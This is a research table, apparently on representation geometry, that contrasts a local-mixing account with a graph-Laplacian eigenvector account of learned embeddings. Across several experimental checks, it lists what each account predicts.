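| Shuffled labels | beats the null model | beats the null model | resemblance |
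| Random smooth vectors on the same graph | about the same as the null model | more variance in the leading eigenvectors | resemblance |
| Uneven degrees, thin grids, trees | layout follows local similarity and may miss the Laplacian drawing | layout follows the matrix named in advance | prediction |
| Whole Gram matrix and subspaces | with local mixing, distances level off after a few steps | distances keep growing; few cross terms | prediction |
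| Weighting f fitted on a ring, checked on a torus | with local mixing, the ratio of weights changes with degree | the same function of λ fits both | prediction |
| One edge doubled | with local mixing, only nearby nodes move | the whole drawing adjusts | prediction |
| Order of appearance | with local mixing, all patterns change together | smooth patterns appear one by one, if learning follows the word-embedding theory | mechanism |
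| Move along one eigenvector | no stronger than a scrambled direction | stronger, and in the direction the map implies | mechanism |
| Average of words 5 and 7 on a line | word 6 is the top prediction | words 5 and 7 are the top predictions | mechanism |
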